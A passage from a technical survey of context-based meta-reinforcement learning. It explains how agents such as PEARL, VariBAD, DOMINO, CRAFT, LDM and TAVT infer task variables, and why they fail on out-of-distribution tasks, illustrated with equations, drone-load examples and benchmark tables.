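where $\lambda$ and n are positive constants and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. With $\lambda = 1$ and n = 2, encodings from different tasks cost about 4 if they lie 0.5 apart and 0.25 if they lie 2 apart. Here z amounts to a task label. The loss pushes a 0.50 kg box away from a 0.51 kg box by the same rule as from a 0.90 kg box, so any sensible ordering of the weights has to come from the encoder's own smoothness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning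 with Flow-Based Task Inference and Adaptive Correction*, argue that similarity between tasks is hard to define across the varied manipulation problems of Meta-World. Yet FOCAL beat most of the newer baselines in their own experiments there.

Contrastive losses set a matching problem instead. Given z from the current episode, a scoring function $\psi$ has to pick out a trajectory $\tau^+$ from the same environment among K candidates, the rest of which come from other environments. The usual objective, InfoNCE, is a lower bound on the mutual information between z and the trajectories:

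$$I_{\mathrm{NCE}}(z;\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{e^{\psi(z,\tau^+)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{\psi(z,\tau_k)}}\right] \le \log K.$$

The bound cannot exceed $\log K$ nats, because picking one item out of K cannot demonstrate more information than that. It can therefore be tight only when K is at least $e^I$, where I is the true mutual information. Mu, Zhuang and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Mutual Information Optimization for Generalized Context in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this becomes a serious problem when several parameters vary at once. If mass, damping and leg length are independent and each accounts for 2 nats, the total is 6 nats and K must be at least 404.

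Their method, DOMINO, splits z into several vectors $z_1, z_2, \dots$ and scores each one separately. With three parts of 2 nats each, the requirement falls to K = 8. The objective rewards each part for its information about the trajectories, penalises information that parts share, and adds a next-state prediction term:

$$\sum_i I_{\mathrm{NCE}}(z_i;\tau) - \sum_{i \ne j} I_{\mathrm{NCE}}(z_i;z_j) + \text{prediction term}.$$

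It doesn't tie any particular part to mass or damping. The designer also has to choose the number of parts. Mu and colleagues set it to the number of varying parameters, which the designer may not know for an unfamiliar robot. The saving depends on the parameters being independent.

The experiments used eight simulated systems with parameters outside the training range. On a half-cheetah with altered mass and damping, PEARL's average return was 530. Three policies trained with PPO scored 674 with an encoder trained by dynamics prediction, 824 with an unsplit contrastive encoder, and 1,034 with DOMINO, which splits z. The same order held in seven of the eight systems, although the spread across five training runs was large (270 to 498 on the half-cheetah). PEARL's low score may be partly due to its different learning algorithm, but the three PPO policies differ only in their encoders, so the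 advantage of splitting z is easier to believe.

### Supervision with the true parameters

A designer who builds the training environments in a simulator already knows their parameters. Humplik, Galashov and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Reinforcement Learning As Task Inference*, use this privileged information during training only. Their encoder outputs a probability distribution $b(c \mid \tau_{:t})$ over the environment parameters c, and its loss is

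$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log b(c \mid \tau_{:t})\big].$$

The true posterior minimises the expected value of this loss. Each training episode first draws c and then generates a trajectory under it, so the recorded c is an exact sample from the posterior given that trajectory. If a drone's loads were drawn uniformly from 0.46 to 0.90 kg, the best Gaussian output before take-off would have a mean of 0.68 kg and a standard deviation of 0.127 kg. An encoder that always output 0.68 kg with a much smaller standard deviation would incur a large loss whenever the load was light or heavy. Given the recorded actions, the posterior also doesn't depend on which policy flew the drone, so the encoder can train on old data from a replay buffer.

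The designer now determines what z represents, so z includes recorded parameters that don't affect control, and the loss doesn't train it to represent anything the designer left out.

Humplik and colleagues trained on 100 tasks and tested on 1,000 others in four environments with sparse or noisy rewards. The supervised agent beat every unsupervised one in all four. They also compared different labels on a harder problem, in which a rolling ball has to discover a hidden sequence of tiles on a 3 × 3 pad. A description of the sequence worked best. The index number of the training task, the actions of an expert trained on that task and a pre-trained task embedding all helped too, but the last two led to more overfitting. The index only identifies the task, so the better results with the full description suggest that the encoder benefits from seeing how tasks are related.

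### Acting on a sample or on the whole belief

PEARL's policy receives one draw from the belief. If that draw is 0.7, the policy can't distinguish a belief concentrated near 0.7 from a very wide one. VariBAD's policy instead receives the mean and variance, $\pi(a \mid s, \mu, \sigma^2)$, which the encoder updates at every step. A drone with such a policy can lift gently while the variance is large, then speed up as the variance shrinks, all within the first flight.

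In theory, the best policy of this kind is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it explores only as far as the information is likely to increase its return in the time remaining. This policy can be computed exactly only for the smallest problems, so VariBAD approximates it by ordinary reinforcement learning on the state and the belief together. In the gridworld where posterior sampling needed six episodes to reach the best possible return, VariBAD achieved that return from the third episode on, averaged over 20 training runs.

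On simulated running robots, VariBAD adapted within the first episode, whereas PEARL performed well only from the third. PEARL then slightly outscored a reference policy that knew the true task, probably because PEARL is built on soft actor-critic, a stronger algorithm than the PPO used for the reference. The full belief therefore helps most when scoring starts immediately, and a few unscored practice episodes remove much of its advantage.

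Humplik and colleagues compared their agent's exploration with PEARL's on PEARL's own hidden-goal task, using PEARL's released code. In each episode, PEARL's robot headed for one guessed point on the semi-circle, while their agent swept along as much of the arc as it could and skipped the parts it had already searched.

### Memory without a separate encoder

A policy can also learn to use its history without any loss for the task variable. RL² (2016) is a recurrent policy that receives the previous action and reward along with the state, and keeps its memory between episodes of the same task. It is trained only to maximise return, so it learns to remember whatever helps it do that. Zintgraf and colleagues note that VariBAD without its decoder and ELBO reduces to this design, and Hoppmann and Scholz describe VariBAD as combining RL² and PEARL. Beck and colleagues distinguish black-box methods,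 such as RL², from task-inference methods, which estimate a belief. Both kinds can in principle act optimally. In Zintgraf and colleagues' experiments, RL² also adapted within one episode, but it learned more slowly and less stably than VariBAD.

RL² learned on-policy. Rakelly and colleagues couldn't get an off-policy recurrent agent to work well, but Humplik and colleagues did in the same year, and their agents needed less data than the on-policy version. Humplik and colleagues put an information bottleneck (a layer of noise with a KL penalty) on top of the recurrent layers and found it crucial for handling the mismatch between old and new trajectories.

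Amago combines off-policy learning with a transformer, a network that uses attention to weigh every earlier step directly. A recurrent network compresses the past into a fixed-size memory at each step, so it can easily lose events from long ago. Like RL², Amago does not explicitly estimate task uncertainty.

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to language models. Its method, ORBIT, gives a model three attempts at a task, keeps the full transcript in the model's context window, and rewards the model for the number of successful attempts. Training used five games, including Minesweeper, Wordle and Blackjack, and the tests used two others, a maze and Mastermind. The table gives success rates on the third attempt for Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters.

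| Training | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22% | 27% |
| Same games, single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| Lin and colleagues' three-attempt training | 55% | 59% |

The middle and last rows used the same games, so the gap between them shows the value of training across attempts. In the maze that gap is only 10 points, and most of the gain comes from ordinary single-attempt training. A 14-billion-parameter version matched GPT-5.2, OpenAI's model of the time. However, the checkpoint in the comparison of model sizes was selected for the best third-attempt results on the test games, which inflates the scores.

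### Beliefs with more than one peak

VariBAD's belief is still a Gaussian in z, so it has a single peak. The decoder can partly make up for this by mapping z to a more complicated belief about the task. In the gridworld, the decoder's predicted chance of reward fell to zero in the cells the agent had visited and stayed positive in the others, a pattern no Gaussian over positions could produce.

FLORA, the method of Wang and colleagues, makes the distribution of z itself more flexible. It draws z from a Gaussian and passes it through a chain of invertible functions called planar flows,

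$$f(z) = z + u\, l(w^{\top} z + b),$$

where u, w and b are learned and l is a smooth function. Each function stretches some regions and leaves others nearly alone, and the density falls wherever the space stretches:

$$\log q_K(z_K) = \log q_0(z_0) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f_k}{\partial z_{k-1}}\right|.$$

One step is enough to produce two peaks. Suppose a single component $z$ has a standard normal distribution and is transformed by $f(z) = z + 2\tanh(3z)$. Near zero this function stretches the line sevenfold, which lowers the density at the centre from 0.40 to 0.06. Away from zero it mostly shifts points outwards, leaving two peaks of height 0.24 near −2.8 and 2.8. A robot's belief should have this shape after the robot has searched the middle of a row of possible goals without finding the goal.

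Wang and colleagues tested FLORA on eight robot-arm problems from Meta-World, each with 40 training and 10 test variants, learning from fixed data sets. It had the highest average success rate on all eight, but mostly by tiny margins. On the pushing problem it scored 50.1 per cent against 49.6 for the next best method, with standard errors above 11 points. The largest gain was on sliding a plate back, 73.3 against 61.8 per cent, with standard errors above 30. FLORA also corrects the critic's overestimates for unfamiliar actions, and the ablations indicate that this correction prevents collapse. The evidence that a multi-peaked belief by itself improves control is therefore weak.

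The exact update of You and Kurniawati is possible because, in their model, the next state is a linear function of learned features and the task variable is the matrix of weights. With a Normal-Wishart prior, a standard distribution over such weights and the noise, Bayes' rule gives a closed-form posterior that the agent can update as data arrive.

### Inferring the task without actions

CRAFT, the method in *Context Representation via Action-Free Transformer encoder-decoder for Meta Reinforcement Learning*, removes the actions from the context data. One part of a transformer attends over the states and another over the rewards, and their combined output gives the mean and variance of z. The loss resembles VariBAD's, with a KL penalty that pulls the distribution of z towards a unit Gaussian. The paper leaves actions out so that the belief describes the environment rather than the policy that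 acted in it, and so that the encoder could learn from demonstrations that have no recorded actions.

The first reason is doubtful. With the actions on record, the policy cancels out of the posterior over tasks. Without them, for a policy that acts on the current state, the posterior becomes

$$p(c \mid s_{0:N}) \propto p(c) \prod_{n} \sum_a \pi(a \mid s_n)\, P^c(s_{n+1} \mid s_n, a),$$

and the policy stays in the formula. A drone that climbs slowly may have a heavy box or may have applied little thrust, and its states alone can't settle which. The paper assumes that, given a long enough trajectory, the states reveal nearly everything the actions would. It defends this for Meta-World, where a controller turns high-level commands into joint movements and their effects show up in the next state.

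The experiment used ML10, the Meta-World test on which PEARL did very badly. One of the baselines, SDVT, extends VariBAD and also trains on virtual tasks.

| Method | Success, training tasks | Success, held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT, predicting rewards | 69% | 19% |
| CRAFT, predicting rewards and next states | 58% | 18% |
| SDVT | 66% | 24% |
| VariBAD | 45% | 10% |

CRAFT succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time on two of the five held-out tasks, placing an object on a shelf and pulling a lever. The experiment did not include a version of CRAFT that kept the actions, so CRAFT's lead over VariBAD may come from the transformer rather than from leaving out the actions.

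### Adding z or multiplying by it

Most of these methods concatenate z with the state. Each unit in the policy's first layer then computes a weighted sum of the state plus a weighted sum of z, so z shifts the unit's activation up or down. This kind of change suits hovering with a heavier box, because the extra weight requires a constant amount of extra thrust.

Actuator inversion reverses the effect of a command. Suppose a mass sits at position s on a line and has to reach zero. A command a pushes it in the direction $c\,a$, where c is 1 in one environment and −1 in the other. A good command is then −cs, which depends on the product of the task variable c and the state s. No weighted sum of s and c equals −cs in both environments.

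Deeper networks can imitate the product. For positions between −1 and 1 and for c equal to 1 or −1, the formula

$$c\,s = |s + c| - 1$$

is exact, and two ReLU units (which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise) can compute the absolute value. But the imitation breaks down when the encoder is unsure. At s = 0.2 with c estimated at 0.5, the true product is 0.1, while the formula gives −0.3. The policy would push the wrong way although the evidence favoured the right environment. A trained network might find a better arrangement, but any ReLU network is piecewise linear in its inputs and can't reproduce the product everywhere.

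A hypernetwork is a network whose output is the weights of another network. Benad and colleagues feed z to a hypernetwork that generates the weights $\omega = h(z)$ of a small adapter inside the policy. The adapter changes the policy's internal features x to

$$\tilde{x} = x + g(x;\, \omega),$$

and g contains terms of the form $W(z)\,x$. Here z multiplies the features, so a change of environment can reverse their sign. Benad and colleagues prove that such adapters can represent functions that no ReLU policy with concatenated z can represent exactly. The same approach works when z is known, as in an earlier method called the Decision Adapter.

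The method trains the hypernetwork only by dynamics prediction, then reuses the adapter weights it generates in the policy and the critic. The policy and critic losses can't change these weights. A variant with a separate hypernetwork for each of the three networks learned more slowly and earned lower returns. However, sharing the weights means that errors in the dynamics model directly affect the policy. Benad and colleagues also expect multiplication to help less when environments differ in their rewards. The CRAFT paper favours concatenation for its simplicity and robustness, and none of its manipulation tasks reverses the effect of a command.

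## Why inference fails on tasks unlike the training tasks

An inferred-context policy turns context data into z, and z into actions. Training tunes both steps on one set of tasks, and none of the encoder losses described so far constrains what the networks do on other tasks. If a drone trained with loads of 0.46 to 0.90 kg picks up a 0.2 kg box, errors can therefore arise in the data it collects, in the z the encoder computes from that data, or in the policy's response to that z.

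### Searching where the training goals were

PEARL's agent starts a new task by drawing z from a unit Gaussian. Since the KL penalty keeps the training tasks' beliefs close to that Gaussian, each draw makes the agent behave as if it were in one of its training tasks, or somewhere between them. This is efficient as long as the new task resembles them. Suppose the point robot from the 2019 hidden-goal experiment trained with goals on a semicircle and now has to find one on the opposite half of the circle. Every draw sends it to the trained half, where it collects only transitions without reward. No training task produces a complete tour of the semicircle with no reward, so training doesn't determine what belief the encoder outputs for such data. PEARL's product of factors still narrows the belief with every transition, so the robot becomes more certain without having learned where to look.

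*Improving Generalization in Meta-RL with Imaginary Tasks from Latent Dynamics Mixture* (Lee and Chung, 2021) tests generalisation to unseen goals in a gridworld. The agent has four episodes of 30 moves to find a hidden goal, and it earns 1 for each step on the goal and loses 0.1 for each step elsewhere. The training goals lay in 18 cells and the test goals in 27 others. VariBAD reached the best possible return on the training goals but failed on most of the test goals, even though two episodes are enough to visit every cell. RL² did well on the test goals early in training and then got worse as it overfitted the training goals. An ideal agent with the same prior would search the 18 training cells first and, if it found nothing, search the rest. Training never rewards searching the rest, because the goal is always in one of those 18 cells.

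### Context data that reflect the policy

The policy's action probabilities cancel out of the posterior over tasks only if the policy acts the same way under any load, and offline meta-reinforcement learning often breaks that condition. There the agent learns from fixed data sets without entering the training environments, and each data set comes from a behaviour policy, usually an expert trained on that one task. If $\pi_\beta^c$ is the expert for environment parameters c, the posterior that fits the training data is

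$$p(c \mid x_{1:N}) \;\propto\; p(c)\prod_{n=1}^{N} \pi_\beta^c(a_n \mid s_n)\, P^c(s'_n \mid s_n,a_n).$$

When the actions in the training data are evidence about the task, an encoder learns to use them to infer the task. At test time the agent collects its own data, and its actions no longer provide that evidence.

Suppose a box is equally likely to be light or heavy. The heavy-box expert applies high thrust in 90 per cent of its transitions, and the light-box expert in 10 per cent. In a new task the drone applies high thrust and shoots upward. High thrust is three times as likely to have this result with a light box, so the correct odds are 3 to 1 for light. But the encoder also treats the high thrust itself as evidence, at 9 to 1 for heavy, because of the experts' habits, and arrives at 3 to 1 for heavy. After three such transitions the correct odds are 27 to 1 for light, while the encoder's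 are 27 to 1 for heavy, so more data make the error worse.

Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024), in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, measured this failure in eight families of simulated robot tasks, each with 20 training tasks. They scaled the returns so that a random agent scores 0 and an expert for the task scores 100. Their OfflinePEARL agent trains PEARL's encoder through the critic on fixed data. In the Ant-Goal family, a four-legged robot trained with goals at a distance of 0.8 or 1.2 from the start, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) goals were at a distance of 1.6. The table compares OfflinePEARL with their own method, ER-TRL, averaged over five seeds.

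| Test goals | Source of the context data | OfflinePEARL | ER-TRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training range | existing data set for that task | 99 | 108 |
| Training range | the agent itself | 49 | 93 |
| Further out | existing data set for that task | 82 | 79 |
| Further out | the agent itself | 20 | 49 |

With an existing data set to infer the test task from, OfflinePEARL's performance fell by 17 points when the goals moved outside the training range. It fell by 50 points when OfflinePEARL had to collect its own data, even for goals inside the training range. Most of its apparent failure to generalise was therefore a failure to infer the task from data it had collected itself. A deployed agent must collect its own data, because an existing data set for a new task requires someone who can already do the task.

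The effect varies a lot between task families. With a one-legged hopper of varying mass, OfflinePEARL's score fell by only 1 point inside the training range and 7 outside when it collected its own data. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues suspected that the mismatch matters most where the experts for different tasks act differently. Their correction helped more in such families, with correlations of about 0.7, but with so few families neither correlation was significant at the 5 per cent level.

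ER-TRL is designed to remove information about the behaviour policy from z. The mutual information between them is the entropy of the behaviour policy minus its entropy given z, and the encoder can change only the entropy given z. ER-TRL therefore trains a generator network to imitate the recorded actions from the state, z and random noise, and trains the encoder to make the generated actions more spread out. A FOCAL-style loss keeps the encodings of different tasks apart. The two losses conflict if each task has its own expert, because a z that identifies the task also identifies the expert. Still, on OOD tasks with self-collected data, ER-TRL beat the four other methods in seven of the eight families, and the margin was significant in four of those seven.

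The problem also arises with mixed behaviour policies and in online training. Wang and colleagues developed FLORA partly because data sets from a mixture of behaviour policies give z a distribution with more peaks than the tasks alone would. For online training, *MetaCARD* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an encoder that lowers its loss by tying tasks to quirks of poor trajectories, and counters this by feeding errors in predicted rewards and values back to the encoder. PEARL's recent-data sampler guards against the same mismatch.

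### A misleading z and an unfamiliar z

Lee and Chung distinguish two ways an agent can fail on a new task even when it has good data. The encoder may not generalise to the task's rewards or dynamics, and so infer a poor z. Even if the encoder infers z correctly, a policy that never trained on that z can't choose the right actions from it.

Their cheetah experiment shows how the two are linked. The training tasks had target speeds of 0 to 0.5 or 3 to 3.5, and the test speeds lay in the gap. PEARL's KL penalty pulls the beliefs for both groups toward the same unit Gaussian, so the two groups may end up side by side. The encoder then has no space between them for a speed of 1.75 and has to place the new task among the slow ones or the fast ones. With a weaker penalty, the groups can lie far apart, and a new task may land in the space between them, where the policy wasn't trained. The penalty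 therefore makes an unfamiliar z less likely but may make a misleading one more likely. It also acts only on beliefs about training tasks, so it can't correct an error that first appears at deployment.

PEARL's policy did poorly on these unseen speeds and on unseen running directions, even after it had gathered context data. A version of VariBAD that also trained on the test tasks had the highest returns in the three robot families, which rules out the explanation that the networks were too small to represent the extra tasks.

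A method can also get a high return with a useless z. Nakhaeinezhadfard and colleagues used simple regressions to predict the true task from z. For a humanoid that must run in a given direction, OfflinePEARL's error was 1.36 with both of their regression methods and showed no variation, which suggests z was the same for every direction. ER-TRL's error was 0.85 or less. Yet when the agents collected their own data, OfflinePEARL had the highest return of the five methods in this family, 67 inside the training range and 59 outside.

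How much can a wrong z cost? *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the extra error in value under one main assumption: for any task, a z computed from that task's history predicts rewards and next states almost as well as the task's true identity would. Call the largest errors $\epsilon_R$ and $\epsilon_P$, the latter in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event). For rewards between 0 and 1, the textbook argument then limits the error in a policy's value to

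$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_P}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ the largest possible return is 100. A reward error of 0.01 lowers the return by at most 1 point, but a transition error of 0.01 can lower it by up to 99, because in the worst case a small misprediction at each step affects every later step. Training reduces both errors only on the training tasks, and on a new kind of task they can be any size.

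### A signal that exists only in simulation

Some agents lack part of the context data once deployed. In *Context-Based Meta Reinforcement Learning for Robust and Adaptable Peg-in-Hole Assembly Tasks* (Shokry, Gomaa and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm has to push a peg into a hole whose estimated position is off by up to 4 mm. Each true position counts as a separate task. The reward is the negative distance between the peg and the true hole, which is available in simulation but not on a real robot. An encoder that needs rewards therefore can't be used on the real robot. An earlier system avoided this problem by trying values of the context variable z one after another, over 20 attempts of 50 steps each.

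Even if the reward had been measured, a single distance would not locate the hole. The hole could be anywhere on a circle around the peg, and holes on opposite sides need opposite movements. Distances from three different points would locate it exactly. But PEARL's encoder first turns each transition into a Gaussian factor that has to cover the whole circle, so most of this information is lost before the factors are combined.

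Shokry and colleagues replaced the reward in the context data with a number m, the sum of the distances the peg moved along each axis, counted as positive where it moved closer to the hole and negative where it moved away. If the peg moves 1 mm sideways and 0.5 mm forward, m is 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 or −1.5, depending on which quadrant the hole is in. The distances come from the arm's joint readings. An uncalibrated camera can supply the signs because it only has to detect whether the peg and the hole got closer in the image.

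In simulation, where both versions received exact signals, the modified agent succeeded in all training and in-distribution test tasks within about 100 steps. When the hole could also be rotated by up to 15 degrees, the original agent succeeded in 10 per cent of trials and the modified one in 90 to 100 per cent. On the real arm, the modified agent reached 100 per cent success within 150 steps, while the original reached 80 per cent after 500. For cases where the peg hides the hole, Shokry and colleagues trained a replacement encoder to output the same beliefs as the first from force-sensor readings. This took 16,000 real transitions for each peg shape.

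### What more training tasks can do

The obvious response to an unfamiliar task is to train on more tasks. Xingtu Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, gives upper bounds that separate what this can fix from what it can't. Let $\theta$ stand for everything the agent learns across tasks and $\phi_i$ for what it adapts to task i, such as z. The n training tasks $M_1,\dots,M_n$ are independent draws from a distribution P, and the target tasks follow Q. The expected gap between the average return on the training tasks and the return on the target tasks is at most

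$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sqrt{2D(P\,\|\,Q)} + \sqrt{\frac{2\,I(\theta;M_{1:n})}{n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n I(\phi_i;M_i\mid\theta)}\,\right].$$

The bound assumes finite state and action sets, a finite horizon and rewards between 0 and 1. D is the KL divergence between the two task distributions. Liu shows that D splits into separate contributions from starting states, dynamics and rewards.

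Only the middle term, which measures how much the shared knowledge depends on the particular training tasks, shrinks as n grows. The mismatch term doesn't contain n, so training on a thousand more loads from 0.46 to 0.90 kg would not reduce it for a 0.2 kg box. The last term remains because the agent has to adapt, and a z that is useful in task i must carry information about task i.

The bound is weak as a numerical guarantee. The first term alone reaches the largest possible return, $1/(1-\gamma)$, once the divergence is 0.5 nats. If training loads are spread evenly over one range and target loads over a wider range that contains it, this happens when the target range is about 1.65 times as wide. When part of the training range lies outside the target range, the divergence is infinite. Adaptation reaches the same limit, because a z that correctly separates even two equally likely tasks carries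 0.693 nats. An infinite upper bound means that this argument gives no guarantee, not that an agent will fail. The result is useful for showing which terms depend on n.

Liu also gives a bound for the case where the target tasks are a small part of a broad training set. It divides a sum over all n training tasks by the number of training tasks of the target kind. Adding unrelated tasks can therefore worsen the bound, while adding tasks helps when the number of relevant ones grows in proportion. Beck and colleagues point out that reliable adaptation to new kinds of manipulation may take tens of thousands of training tasks, whereas the largest Meta-World benchmark trains on 45.

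### Training on tasks that nobody built

Virtual tasks are the main remedy. The designer mixes the task variables of real training tasks, lets a decoder work out what rewards such a task would give, and trains the policy on the result. Lee and Chung's method, Latent Dynamics Mixture (LDM), mixes the variables $z^1,\dots,z^M$ of M training tasks as

$$z^\alpha = \sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha^i z^i, \qquad (\alpha^1,\dots,\alpha^M) \sim \beta\cdot\mathrm{Dirichlet}(1,\dots,1) - \frac{\beta-1}{M}.$$

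The Dirichlet distribution here draws non-negative weights that sum to 1, with every such combination equally likely. The weights $\alpha^i$ also sum to 1 for any $\beta$. At $\beta = 1$ the virtual task always lies between the real ones, and a larger $\beta$ allows negative weights and therefore extrapolation.

With two tasks and $\beta = 2$, the weights are $2u - 0.5$ and $1.5 - 2u$, where u is uniform between 0 and 1, so each ranges from −0.5 to 1.5. Suppose a 0.5 kg load has z = −1 and a 0.9 kg load has z = 1. The mixture is then $2 - 4u$, which is uniform between −2 and 2, so half of the virtual tasks lie outside the range of the two real ones. If z rises linearly with mass, the virtual tasks cover 0.3 to 1.1 kg. Reaching the 0.2 kg box would require $\beta = 2.5$.

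Mixtures of many tasks cluster near the average of those tasks. Lee and Chung mix 14 tasks at a time in most experiments, and at $\beta = 1$ the standard deviation of the mixtures is $1/\sqrt{15}$, or about a quarter, of the tasks' own standard deviation. Doubling $\beta$ doubles the standard deviation of the mixtures. This fits their results with the four-legged robot and its ring of goals, where $\beta = 1$ produced goals mostly near the start. They chose $\beta = 2$ there, even though the test goals lay between the training goals.

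LDM trains 14 ordinary workers and 2 mixture workers in parallel. Each ordinary worker acts in a real training task, and a VariBAD-style encoder and decoder learn only from these workers' trajectories. A mixture worker also moves through a real training environment, but it receives the decoder's predicted reward for the mixed z instead of the true reward. The policy, an RL²-style recurrent network with its own encoder, learns from both kinds of worker. Each iteration uses new tasks and new mixture weights.

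For this to work, the decoder's input has to be restricted. Otherwise it learns that the cells outside the 18 training goals never give reward, and it predicts zero reward there whatever z is. In the gridworld, Lee and Chung randomly blank 70 per cent of the decoder's next-state input, which forces it to rely on z. With this change the agent reached 19 of the 27 test goals on average. It searched the training cells first and then the others, which is the second stage that ordinary training never rewards. In a variant with goals beyond the training cells, a higher $\beta$ raised the return on those goals but lowered it on goals between the training cells.

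LDM invents rewards but leaves the physics alone, so it can't create a virtual load. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Aware Virtual Training*, extend the idea to dynamics. They also found that the virtual data often didn't match the z that had produced them, since encoding these data again gave a different z. Their method, TAVT, works as follows:

1. The encoder learns to place tasks at distances that reflect how different they are. The target distance between tasks i and j is the average over recorded states and actions of $|R_i - R_j| + \eta\, W_2(P_i, P_j)$, where $\eta$ is a weight and $W_2$, the Wasserstein distance, is simply the distance between the two next states if the outcomes are certain.
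2. A decoder learns to predict rewards and next states from z. It also supplies the $R$ and $P$ in step 1, as the true functions are unknown.
3. The encoder computes one z from the whole replay buffer and another from recent exploration data, and a loss pulls the second toward the first. At test time only exploration data exist.
4. TAVT mixes the z's with the LDM formula, takes real states and actions, and lets the decoder fill in the rewards and next states of the virtual task.
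5. The encoder reads these virtual transitions, and a loss penalises any gap between its output and the mixed z. A second network learns to tell virtual transitions from real ones, which pushes the decoder to make them realistic.
6. Soft actor-critic trains the policy on real and virtual transitions together.

In a new task, the agent explores with mixed values of the context variable z instead of samples from a unit Gaussian, so its first episodes cover more behaviour than one would expect from the training tasks alone.

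Generated dynamics were harder to use than generated rewards. Errors in the predicted next states made the critic overestimate values, so Kim and colleagues blend each prediction with the recorded next state. In their two task families with varying mass, the best blend was one tenth prediction and nine tenths recorded state. The virtual tasks in these families therefore keep most of the dynamics of a real training task.

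### TAVT's experiments

Kim and colleagues tested on simulated robots whose training range has a hole in it, with five seeds per method.

| What varies | Training tasks | Test tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah's target speed | 0–0.5 and 3–3.5 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 |
| Ant's direction, two tasks | 0°, 90° | 45°, 135°, 315° |
| Ant's direction, four tasks | 0°, 90°, 180°, 270° | 45°, 135°, 225°, 315° |
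| Distance to ant's goal | 0–1 and 2.5–3 | 1.75 |
| Body mass of hopper and walker (multiple of normal) | 0–0.5 and 3–3.5 | 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25, 2.75 |

Only the test of the ant with two training directions requires extrapolation. The other tests use tasks between the training tasks, which are the tasks that mixing produces. TAVT outperformed the other methods on OOD tasks, and on the cheetah, ant goal and walker tasks it performed nearly as well as a version that had also trained on the test tasks. Kim and colleagues removed TAVT's components one at a time in two task families, and every removal lowered the return.

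The experiments also used two robot-arm problems from Meta-World: reaching a goal point and pushing an object to a goal point. In the standard version, training and test goals come from the same region. For interpolation, the arm trains on goals in the outer part of the region and is tested on goals in the inner part. For extrapolation, it trains on the inner part and is tested on the outer part. The table gives average success rates.

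| Method | Reach | Reach, interpolation | Reach, extrapolation | Push | Push, interpolation | Push, extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| VariBAD | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| LDM | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| RL² | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Amago | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
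| MAML | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.94 | 0.78 | 0.55 |
| TAVT | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

PEARL's three results on reaching are the same within their standard deviations of 0.14 to 0.21. It was already weak on goals from its training region, so these rows show that TAVT, which builds on PEARL, learned the arm tasks far better overall, but they don't isolate an OOD drop. The drop is clear in methods that did well on goals from the training region. For example, RL² fell from 0.98 to 0.38 on pushing, and MAML fell from 0.97 to 0.48 on reaching.

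The columns may also differ in how hard their goals are. Amago, VariBAD and LDM all did better on the inner goals after training only on the outer ones than they did in the standard version, so the inner goals may be easier. The baselines ran with their original code and default settings. The off-policy methods, including PEARL and TAVT, trained for 10 million steps, and the on-policy methods trained for 100 million.

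### Continuing to learn in the new task

All of these methods freeze their weights at deployment, whereas MAML keeps updating its weights by gradient steps in a new task, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning from a well-chosen starting point. Beck and colleagues place the two approaches at opposite ends of a trade-off between specialisation and generalisation. A network that has learned its whole adaptation procedure from the training tasks can adapt extremely fast to similar ones. It may need to try a harmful action only once, whereas a gradient method may repeat it several times while estimating a gradient. But such a network is unlikely to acquire a skill that none of its training tasks required. A gradient method can do so given enough data, though it generally needs many episodes and has only the usual weak guarantees of policy gradients. MAML's 0.48 on extrapolated reaching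 shows that the ability to keep learning helps little within a short test.

What an agent learned in training can also hurt its performance on new tasks. In Beck and colleagues' example of the semicircle of goals, the habit of sweeping along the arc still helps somewhat if the new semicircle is larger, but it slows the agent down if the goals are on the opposite side. They add that any kind of meta-learning can be catastrophic when the test tasks differ enough from the training tasks.

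The peg-in-hole robot combines the two approaches. When the hole is 10 to 40 mm from the estimate, compared with 4 mm in training, Shokry and colleagues keep the policy fixed and adjust the encoder by gradient descent. The robot draws values of z from its current belief for 100 steps, and the update then makes the values that moved the peg toward the hole more probable. Two further terms stop the belief from narrowing too early or jumping too far in one update. This reached 100 per cent success but took up to 7,000 steps, equal to 140 attempts of the usual 50 steps. Holes within the training range had taken at most 150 steps.

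## Computing the task variable from known statistics

If someone weighs a drone's load before take-off, the policy can receive the weight as z, and the drone doesn't have to infer it in flight. This removes errors caused by poor context data or a poor encoder. Errors can still come from supplying the wrong quantities, measuring them inaccurately, or the policy responding badly to values it never met in training.

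### Parameters as extra inputs

The simplest known-context policy takes four steps to build and use:

1. The designer lists the environment parameters that matter and picks a range for each, such as a load of 0.46 to 0.90 kg.
2. At the start of each training episode, the simulator draws a value c from these ranges and runs the episode with it.
3. The policy and the critic receive c next to the state, so they learn $\pi(a \mid s,c)$ and $Q(s,a,c)$.
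4. At deployment, someone measures, looks up or estimates c for the new environment, and the policy acts on that value with its weights frozen.

The first two steps are ordinary domain randomisation. Only the extra input is new.

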